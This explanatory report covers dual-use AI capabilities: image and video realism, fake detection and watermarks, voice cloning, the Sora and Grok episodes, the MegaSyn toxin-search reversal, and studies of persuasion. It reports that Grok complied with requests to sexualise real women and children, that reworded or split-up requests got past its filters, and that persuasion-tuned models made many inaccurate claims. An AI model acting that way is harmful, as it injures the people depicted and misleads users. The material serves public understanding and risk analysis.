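# AI capabilities that are both the product and the hazard: how labs decide, set limits and compete

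## Why a better product can be a more dangerous one

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data to produce text, images, speech or software, and increasingly to carry out whole tasks on a computer. A few companies, known as labs, build the most capable ones; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They compete on how well their models work, but some of the abilities customers pay for are useful to people who want to do harm for the same reason they are useful to customers. An image generator whose pictures pass for photographs is useful to both advertising agencies and swindlers. A program that finds mistakes in other software helps engineers repair them, but it also helps thieves use them to break in.

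### The terms

A product metric measures a quality that a lab trains a model to have and uses to sell it. Examples include how realistic a model's images are, what share of users approve of its answers, and how long a task it can complete.

Misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm on purpose. This definition leaves out accidents, as does *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023). A driver who rams a shop window to rob the shop misuses a car, but one who skids into it on ice does not. The definition also leaves out a model's own misconduct, which would be more like a car swerving into the window by itself. Anderljung and Hazell concede that "harm" is a contested and political word, and they keep to cases that most people would recognise as harmful.

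An ability is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The idea is much older than AI. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) notes that the doctor who first made the explosive used in Alfred Nobel's dynamite studied its power to lower blood pressure. The paper adds that most scientific research is dual-use in some way, so knowing only that an ability is dual-use doesn't help much in judging it.

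A lab worried about a dual-use ability can limit the ability itself or restrict how people use it. To set a capability limit, a developer deliberately makes a product able to do less or leaves out a function. Commercial drones, for example, have a geofence, a preset virtual boundary at which they stop and hover, no matter who is flying them. A safeguard leaves the ability in place and restricts what people do with it. An email service can carry any message, but its spam filter keeps some out of the inbox. In AI models, the usual safeguards are refusals, filters and account monitoring. Safeguards need not make the product worse. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in stopping it.

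How much a dangerous ability matters depends on its marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which deals with models that anyone can download, gives examples of low and high marginal risk. A language model that supplies biological facts already on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. Image models added a great deal of harm even though people had made fake sexual images in Photoshop for years, because users can now adapt a model to one particular person and then produce the images without any expertise.

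### Side effects and the product itself

Suppose a chatbot has learned the recipe for a toxin from its training data. This hazard is a side effect, because nobody subscribes to an office assistant for the recipe. If the maker could cleanly delete it, the product would lose no customers, and training the chatbot to refuse the subject would lose almost none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a real version of this, in which several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards affect a narrow range of requests and leave the writing and coding that customers pay for as good as before.

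A convincing photograph of something that never happened is hazardous because it looks real. The lab trained and sold the model on that realism, so the lab cannot remove the hazard without removing something customers want.

The line between the two is not sharp. Most of a chemistry assistant's job is helping chemists see why an experiment failed, and reciting recipes is incidental to it. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, recent evaluations of chatbots for biological threats found that the information was accessible without them. The models instead added help with troubleshooting and the unwritten know-how that non-experts lack. As assistants improve at their ordinary work, a hazard that began as a side effect can become part of the product.

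### Three degrees of connection

Where the hazard does belong to the product, the connection may still be tight or loose, and a lab's options depend on which.

The link between a product's quality and its danger is strongest when the product metric and the harm are nearly the same quantity. Realism is a clear example, because a good image model and a successful fake both depend on viewers being unable to tell a synthetic picture from a photograph. One training method aims for this almost directly. In a generative adversarial network, as *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* explains, two programs train together. A generator produces samples, a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and the generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator. The samples in that paper are molecules, but the same method has produced convincing human faces. Most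 current image generators learn in other ways, but customers still judge the results by whether they look real.

The two quantities are only nearly the same, because deception needs a false claim as well as a good picture. A flawless image of an imaginary kitchen deceives nobody who sees it in a catalogue of computer-made designs. Measures such as labels can therefore help somewhat. Reducing the realism is much less promising, because it would hurt the catalogue's publisher as much as a swindler.

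The connection is looser where one skill serves both helpful and harmful ends and only the user's purpose differs, as in finding software flaws. A defender who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it must do the same work to find it. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of asking a chatbot how best to hack a certain network, a question that either a criminal or a security professional doing routine work might ask. Whether the answer does harm depends on context that the chatbot's maker often lacks. Even a company that can see every request must still sort legitimate searches for flaws from malicious ones, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* notes, because such a search is not in itself misuse. Bengio and colleagues write that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for undiscovered flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, and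 they warn that such tools may lead attackers to the same flaws.

Unlike realistic output, a list of software flaws harms nobody until someone acts on it. The software's owner can fix the flaws before anyone exploits them, so the risk depends largely on who receives the list and when.

Labs can also remove the dangerous part of some abilities without making the model much less useful. Some specialist biology seems to be an example, because few customers need help to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a model without that knowledge could still explain a vaccine or help to plan a clinical trial. That is the reasoning behind attempts to filter biological training data. How much usefulness is lost depends on how much of the useful knowledge is also dangerous, and Campbell, Herington and White (2026) measured this for chemistry in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*. They trained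 a neural network to predict a harmless property of molecules, how readily each dissolves in fat rather than water. They then labelled the top slice of the data "sensitive" and tried to make the network bad at predicting that slice alone.

Leaving the sensitive molecules out did not work when they made up a tenth or a half of the data, because the network extrapolated from the rest. Replacing them with similar but wrong molecules worked better. When a tenth of the data was sensitive, the strongest version of this method eliminated the network's accuracy on the sensitive molecules and reduced its accuracy on the others by only 12%. When half was sensitive, the reductions were 77% and 38%. At nine tenths, the sensitive predictions again became worthless, but the network also lost 60% of its accuracy on the other molecules, which left little of the product. The percentages come from a small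 network and a stand-in property, so they do not carry over to a chatbot, but a dangerous capability can probably be removed with less damage to the rest when it is a small part of the subject.

A single product can show more than one of these connections. The maker of an image model can remove sexual pictures from the training data, which hinders one kind of abuse and makes little difference to most customers. Removing them does not reduce the realism that a political forger wants.

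### The MegaSyn experiment

The best-known demonstration came from people at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases. They had never thought of their work as dangerous. In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the firm to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, soon decided to test MegaSyn, the firm's program for designing molecules.

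MegaSyn works by proposing molecules and scoring them. The program generates a candidate, other models predict how that candidate would behave in the body, and a score made from those predictions steers the search towards better candidates. Reduced to its outline, the usual score is

score = predicted useful activity − predicted toxicity

so the search moves towards molecules that might treat a disease and away from those that might poison the patient. For the experiment the researchers reversed the second term:

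score = predicted activity + predicted toxicity

Urbina and Ekins used open data and a 2015 Mac to generate a list of about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in less than six hours. The list included known chemical weapons that were not in the training data. It also included many new molecules, a good number of which were predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina was unsettled by how ordinary the run had been. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he told the magazine. He and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and they did not narrow the list or test any of the molecules on it.

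A program can steer away from poisons only if its score includes some way of recognising them, and anyone with access to that score can steer towards poisons instead by changing a plus or minus sign. The same skill therefore serves both purposes. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, attributes the hazard to how easily the researchers redirected the search and how much it then yielded. The review also infers that better methods for finding molecules that bind to difficult disease targets will be better at finding harmful molecules.

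A drug company can't safely remove the hazard by making its program worse at predicting toxicity. Campbell and colleagues point out that accurate toxicity prediction protects people from unintended harm when a program invents new compounds, so weakening it would take a protection away from every patient to hinder the rare person who wants to make a poison. Designers have kept toxicity prediction in their programs. For example, *HybridMolGen*, a molecule generator from 2026, has mandatory toxicity filters, and its makers acknowledge that the same method could generate toxic compounds.

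The experiment is much weaker evidence that AI puts chemical weapons within reach. Nobody synthesised any of the molecules. *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a post on Ekins's website, calls the work "incredibly preliminary" because the team had not looked into whether some of the new molecules could be made at all. The list consisted of predictions, some of them presumably wrong. The weapons scholar Margaret Kosal, quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, sees a "huge gap" between predicting a structure and making the substance and establishing its properties. She argues that even well-known poisons are hard for chemists to handle safely, and that the difficulty is greater with poisons no one has studied.

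On balance, the added risk from MegaSyn itself looks small, but this is because of barriers outside the software that its maker does not control. Brackmann and colleagues, who work at the Swiss laboratory that co-organises the conference, observe that ways of making the traditional chemical weapons are known and partly published. Anyone set on such a weapon would find an old one easier to make than a new design. But Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that such a quick supply of candidates could still speed up the making of lethal weapons. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* lists specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and tacit expertise as what limits the danger for now, and warns that AI models are gradually overcoming these obstacles.

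A lab could always weaken the product to make it safer, but the value lost often outweighs the harm prevented. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell imagine a language model that may not produce any text about violence. The rule would stop some harmful writing, but also a student's essay on a war novel. They call this balance between preventing harm and losing legitimate value the misuse-use tradeoff. It is hardest to manage when the ability that makes the product dangerous is also the one customers want.

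## Realistic images, video and voices

That balance is hardest to strike for realism. Labs measure realism by how closely a generated image resembles a photograph, and scammers want the same close resemblance.

### How labs measure realism

The standard score for an image generator is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. Researchers collect a large set of photographs and a large set of generated images, and run both through Inception, a neural network that has learned to recognise objects. Near its last layer the network turns each image into a list of numbers, usually 2,048 of them, which describe shapes and textures instead of single pixels. FID treats each set of lists as a bell-shaped cloud of points and measures how far apart the two clouds are:

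FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(CCᵣ)^½)

Here m is the average list for the generated images and mᵣ the average for the real ones. The first term is therefore the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, and it grows if, say, the generated faces are too smooth on average. C and Cᵣ are covariance matrices, tables of how much each number varies from image to image and which numbers rise and fall together. The second term compares these tables and is zero when they match. (Tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal.)

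With only one number per image, the formula simplifies to (m − mᵣ)² + (s − sᵣ)², where s is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose the photographs average 5 with a spread of 2. A perfect generator would score 0 on both terms, while one that produced the same face, exactly average, every time would score 0 on the first and 4 on the second.

A low FID does not guarantee that any single picture is convincing. The score compares averages and spreads over thousands of images, and a sixth finger on one hand barely moves either. Labs therefore also use blind votes. A voter types a request, sees one image from each of two models without knowing which made which, and picks the better one. A rating system from chess then turns the votes into a league table. If two models have ratings a and b, the first should win with probability

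1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means that voters choose that model's image about 64% of the time. Voters also like pretty pictures and ones that follow the request closely, so the ratings don't measure realism alone. But when someone has asked for a photograph, a waxy face loses votes.

Labs can train on these preferences as well as report them. In post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of data, a lab can build a second model that predicts which image people will prefer. The lab can then adjust the generator until its images score higher with the second model.

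### The limit on detection

As a lab makes generated images more like real ones, it also removes the differences that detectors rely on. Total variation (TV) measures how much difference remains. For any yes-or-no test of an image, such as whether both eyes reflect the same window, some share of photographs and some share of generated images will pass. TV is the largest difference between those two shares that any test could produce. It is 0 if generated images have exactly the same statistics as photographs and 1 if a perfect test exists.

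Now show a detector equal numbers of real and generated images, one at a time. The detector can go wrong by flagging a real image or by passing a generated one. Le Cam's lemma, a statistical theorem that *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies to AI-generated content, puts the smallest possible sum of those two error rates at 1 − TV. Since each kind of image makes up half of the total, the overall error rate is half of that sum, and the best possible detector is right with probability

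1 − ½(1 − TV) = ½(1 + TV)

If the total variation distance (TV) between real and AI-generated content is 0.3, the best possible detector is right 65% of the time. If TV is 0.02, it is right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used TV to set a limit of this kind on detectors of AI-written text, and *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) derived one for images.

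Detectors are less useful where most pictures are real, as on a news site. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains that the share of fakes a detector catches can exceed the share of real images it wrongly flags by no more than TV, the total variation distance between the distributions of real and fake images. If TV is 0.02 and the site accepts false alarms on 1% of real photographs, its detector can catch at most 3% of the fakes. Among 10,000 pictures of which 100 are fake, it would catch at most three fakes and wrongly flag 99 real pictures.

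The limit loosens for a detector that sees many images from the same source. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), TV for a batch of n independent samples is at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2), where δ is the TV for one sample. By that formula, 67 images are enough for 95% accuracy when δ is 0.3, and about 15,000 when δ is 0.02. This helps a platform catch an account that posts many fakes, but it doesn't help a voter looking at one photograph.

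FID and TV are different measures, since two sets of images can have the same averages and spreads and still differ in ways a good detector would notice. Today's generators probably leave such traces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title, so software already picks up clues that people miss. But a forger with a copy of a detector can train a generator against it, as a generative adversarial network trains its generator against its discriminator, and each clue removed lowers TV.

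### Watermarks

An invisible watermark avoids the limit by deliberately making the lab's images differ from photographs in a way that people can't see but a program with a secret key can detect. The total variation distance (TV) between marked images and photographs is then close to 1, even though the two look alike.

In a simplified scheme, the key lists 1,000 places in a picture and whether each should be made very slightly lighter or darker. The generator adjusts the picture to match, and a checking program later counts how many places agree with the key. An ordinary photograph will agree at about 500 of them by chance. If a marked image still agrees at 600 after someone has compressed and resized it, it can be identified with confidence, because fewer than one ordinary photograph in a billion would agree at that many places by chance.

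Visible marks are the easiest for a forger to remove. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), an experiment with clips from Google's Veo 3.1, cropped them out so that viewers would not notice them. An invisible mark takes more work, but a forger can add noise to the picture and have another model redraw it, which keeps the scene and can bring the count back towards 500.

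Watermarks also cover only the generators whose makers add them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download and alter, can delete the step that adds the mark, so an unmarked picture may still be AI-generated. Even an intact mark is useful only if an app or a person checks for it. Checking would do little for some victims, since a fake nude of a schoolteacher humiliates her even if her pupils know that a computer made it.

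### How well people tell real from fake

How well people spot AI-generated images depends heavily on which fakes researchers show them. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users were right only 54% of the time over 233 sessions of 20 pictures each. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 classified portraits with an average accuracy of 85.2%.

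The two experiments used different generators, but much of the gap probably comes from how the images were selected. Pavão ran each request through Midjourney v7 several times and kept the most realistic result. A scammer can do the same, so the lower figure seems the better guide to deliberate deception and the higher one to the portraits people come across by chance. Even in Kim and Kim's experiment, accuracy fell with age among people who took the test on a phone, by about 0.6 percentage points per year, or 18 points over 30 years.

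Some people are clearly good at the task. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), 34% of the participants who saw at least ten images got nine or more of their first ten right. Only about 1% would have done so by guessing.

Video is harder than Kim and Kim's portraits. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The viewers were right 62.5% of the time, so by the formula above, TV for clips like these must be at least 0.25. Their average prediction beforehand was close, at 62%, but they overestimated how they ranked against other people by 12.8 percentile points. Viewers who were overconfident in their individual judgments were also more likely to think the clips were real and to say they would share them,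 though this is only a correlation.

Footage of disasters and other crises matters more, and people are not much better at judging whether it is real. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged 16,038 generated clips and 1,812 real ones, with three reviewers per clip. They recognised the generated clips in 60.3% of judgments and the real ones in 71.9%, with answers of "uncertain" counted as wrong. So in more than a quarter of judgments on real footage, the reviewer either thought it was generated or was uncertain. Convincing fakes do harm partly by making real recordings easier to dismiss.

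A voice clone can deceive listeners about whether a voice is real and about who is speaking. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both on 604 people, using clones of 220 speakers made with ElevenLabs software. Listeners who knew that some clips were synthetic correctly identified clones 60.8% of the time and real voices 67.4% of the time. A separate group, who did not know that AI was involved, heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a clone of the other speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely matched two different people with similar voices, so they were not just saying yes to everything. The second test is closer to a phone call from somebody claiming to be a relative.

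In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 50 listeners each and found that clones can sound as real as human voices but not more real, whereas some generated faces in other studies looked more real than real ones. They also point out that the likeness matters most to people who have lost the ability to speak, who can use a clone to talk in something like their own voice. A clone that their family could tell apart from them would be a worse product. A lab worried about impersonation can therefore change little about the voice itself without failing those customers, which is one reason some labs have held back cloning models altogether.

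Losses to voice-cloning fraud are hard to count because victims often cannot say whether the familiar voice that asked them for money was machine-made. The cost of making a fake is clearer. In January 2024, a call imitating President Biden's voice told Democratic voters in New Hampshire, tens of thousands of them by one estimate, not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs' software, which cost as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million and criminally charged, and the telephone company that carried it was fined $1 million.

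### Sora

The first version of Sora, OpenAI's realistic video generator, appeared in early 2024. In September 2025 the company launched a Sora app for the general public, with a new model and a likeness feature that let people insert themselves into short videos. OpenAI hoped to build a social network around sharing these videos. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, the app topped Apple's charts and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

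Users of OpenAI's Sora soon made videos of people who had not agreed to appear, including Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recounts that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after family estates and an actors' union protested. The restriction limited whom the videos could show without making them less realistic.

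By January 2026 downloads of Sora had fallen by 45%. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close the app, the website and the service through which other companies used the model. Sora was using a lot of computing power when every leading lab was short of it, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business customers. The week before the announcement, its head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" in favour of coding and business users. A deal with Disney, which was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion, ended before any money changed hands.

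Safety seems to have been a lesser reason for the closure. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* notes that closing the app also rid the company of a category of copyright and safety risk ahead of a possible stock market listing. Those risks might not have been enough to end the app if it had still been growing. The closure did little to make realistic video harder to produce, since Google and Midjourney had comparable generators and OpenAI's own team continued researching how to simulate the world for robotics.

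### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. Anyone on X can address it in a public thread and get a public reply. For most of 2025 it trailed far behind ChatGPT in the app rankings. After Musk left his government post that May, he pressed staff to make Grok more popular and promoted a metric called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to it. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported this for The Washington Post in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, based on interviews with former employees and internal documents.

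According to the same reporting, the company pursued that number by releasing flirtatious AI companions with instructions to hold users' attention and by relaxing its rules on sexual material. Staff who rated Grok's outputs had once skipped such material so that the model would not learn to make it. By summer, one person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI nudes was fine. That person often saw requests to "undress" somebody and estimated that the bot complied about 90% of the time.

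xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X usually found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, a method that does not detect newly generated images. None of these problems appeared in the annual risk reports that X must file under EU law. X has filed three, and none of them assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

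In late December 2025, X gave its users a Grok feature for altering photographs. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in The New York Times, reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and over 4.4 million in the nine days after. Many users were asking it to undress women and children in real photographs.

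The most widely quoted count of sexualised Grok images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales to an estimated 3,002,712 of all the images produced. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales to about 23,000.

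With a sample of that size, the sampling error in the three million figure is small, about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on far fewer pictures and could plausibly be anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000. CCDH's definition matters much more than sampling error. It covered any picture of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid. The person did not have to be real or to have objected, so three million is not a count of non-consensual images.

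Conger and colleagues made their own, narrower estimate by running 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checking a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts over the nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted far fewer items at its peak in 2023, 43,000, though these were videos rather than still images.

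Tools for realistically undressing people in photographs already existed, so better pictures don't explain that difference. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), abusers used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the fake in private and then distribute it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often already in the thread, and Grok published the fake by replying. Most of Grok's marginal risk came from this convenience.

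X responded on 8 January by limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use it to undress people in images. X added further technical restrictions on 14 January, according to The Independent. It said that nobody would be able to prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and attributed unexpected results to users hacking its prompts.

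The January restrictions had obvious gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still granted those for leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that its separate app and website still made sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) described safeguards that blocked the most direct requests but said creative wording could get around them.

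Meanwhile, the Grok app was doing well, and the numbers Musk was watching were no reason for him to stop. Average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, and the app entered Apple's top ten. It is unclear how many of the people downloading it came for the image editing and how many had only heard about Grok in the news.

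Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%. The abuse occurred throughout the five weeks rather than in one burst.

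The 65% and the later 3% are not comparable because they measure different things. CCDH counted anyone in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about a real person that Grok had fulfilled. Fontana's team also could not see the private app or the 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, some of which moderators may have removed. Public abuse on X surely shrank, since far fewer people could generate images at all, but these two percentages don't show by how much.

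The requests also help explain why some got past the filters. Users asked Grok to undo two buttons, make a dress transparent or copy a costume from a second picture, and seldom needed to ask for a nude. Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change, and a filter that checks each request separately may not flag any of them. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. A model labelled nearly a quarter of those targeted as private individuals, but those labels were right only about half the time.

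In June the magazine WIRED found that Grok's website was still hosting dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including an American politician. xAI took down the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was by then preparing to sell shares, and it estimated in its filing that the legal risks from Grok came to more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

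A lab can sell a realistic image generator without letting users undress people in photographs, and most of xAI's rivals placed strict limits on editing pictures of real people. At xAI, the product became tied to the harm because the company had chosen attention as its metric, and sexual material held people's attention.

The company, now called SpaceXSI, blames the people who make the requests. When Virginia and Oregon sued it in November 2026, it replied that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics" and that offenders should be prosecuted. It has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Pursuing individuals could help, because the abuse is concentrated. Of the 839 users whom Fontana and colleagues linked to confirmed cases, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of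 the cases, and the nine most active users for a fifth. The other 669 users each appeared once in the sample, and banning someone after a first request does not help the person in that picture.

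## Persuasive models

xAI counted the seconds that people spent talking to Grok. A chatbot that keeps people talking can also change what they believe, and customers often want it to. A nervous patient may need talking into a vaccination, and a student who has misunderstood a proof needs somebody to argue him out of the mistake. A propagandist or a seller of worthless investments wants the same ability for worse ends.

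Labs compete on whether users approve of a model's answers, and they rarely advertise persuasiveness. But approval probably depends on some of the qualities that make a model persuasive, such as fluency, confidence and a ready supply of arguments. A lab that is only trying to make its model popular can therefore make it more persuasive as well.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Asking people whether an argument is convincing shows only what they think of the argument. To find out whether it changes their minds, researchers ask how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then talk to a model that argues for the statement, and the researchers ask again. A control group has no such conversation, because people's answers can drift between one asking and the next. Chance decides who goes into which group, so the two should start out with much the same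 opinions. The result is a number of percentage points:

effect = average agreement after the conversation − average final agreement in the control group

If the first average is 58 and the second is 48, the model moved average opinion by 10 points. That could mean everyone moved by 10, or one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They paid 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss a political opinion with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a set position. The opinions came from a politically balanced list of 707 on subjects such as housing, immigration and public sector pay. People could collect their fee and leave after two turns, but on average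 they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

Conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then widely used in ChatGPT, moved people's opinions 2.94 points (41%) more than a 200-word message written by the model. In a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive, though many people had feared that persuasiveness would rise steadily with size. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training, and found that ten times as much computation added about 1.59 points. To isolate the effect of size, they also gave open-weight models of different sizes the same training in conversation, and found a similar gain of 1.83 points. Among models that the labs had given further training by their own methods, size had no reliable effect.

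The labs' own post-training seems to explain much of that. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.62 points, and its March 2025 version moved them by 11.76. Compared directly, the two differed by 3.50 points. They are thought to be the same size, so the difference presumably came from OpenAI's post-training. The researchers estimate that a lab would need roughly a hundred times as much computation to get the same gain from size alone. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and xAI's Grok 3 (9.05), which are thought to be considerably larger. OpenAI had released the newer GPT-4o as a better all-round assistant, and outsiders can't tell which change in its training made it more persuasive.

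Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The second used a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, the separate model scored them, and the person saw the highest-scoring one. This added 2.32 points for open-weight models but only about 0.63 for the labs' finished models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

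Instructions mattered about as much as this training. The researchers tried eight, including instructions to tell stories and to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the bare instruction.

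Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and others also received details such as age and party. Many people had expected tailoring to be the most dangerous technique.

### What happened to accuracy

The number of checkable claims a model made best explains most of these differences. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

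Many of these claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% scored above 50 out of 100. But instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

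The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large open-weight model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real facts. False claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes probably runs out of good ones, and most listeners can't check them fast enough to notice.

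The researchers estimate that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Such a model would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (29.7%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

### Small models

A lab that offers its best model only through accounts can watch for propagandists and ban them, but it can't do this when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. The choice-of-replies method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, though the method used a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o to choose the replies.

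Two later papers describe attempts to train small models directly to persuade. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten questions, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court. Some read texts from a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on conspiracy websites, and others read texts from the same model after further training on persuasive arguments. The further training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. A third stage, which taught the model to prefer the more successful of two arguments, had almost no additional effect.

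This result is hard to interpret. Imitating persuasive text helped here but not in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the comparison was with a conspiracy-trained model that may have argued badly. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, although written messages from similar models had shifted opinions in the British experiments. People also read the texts without being able to reply, and models have been most persuasive in conversation.

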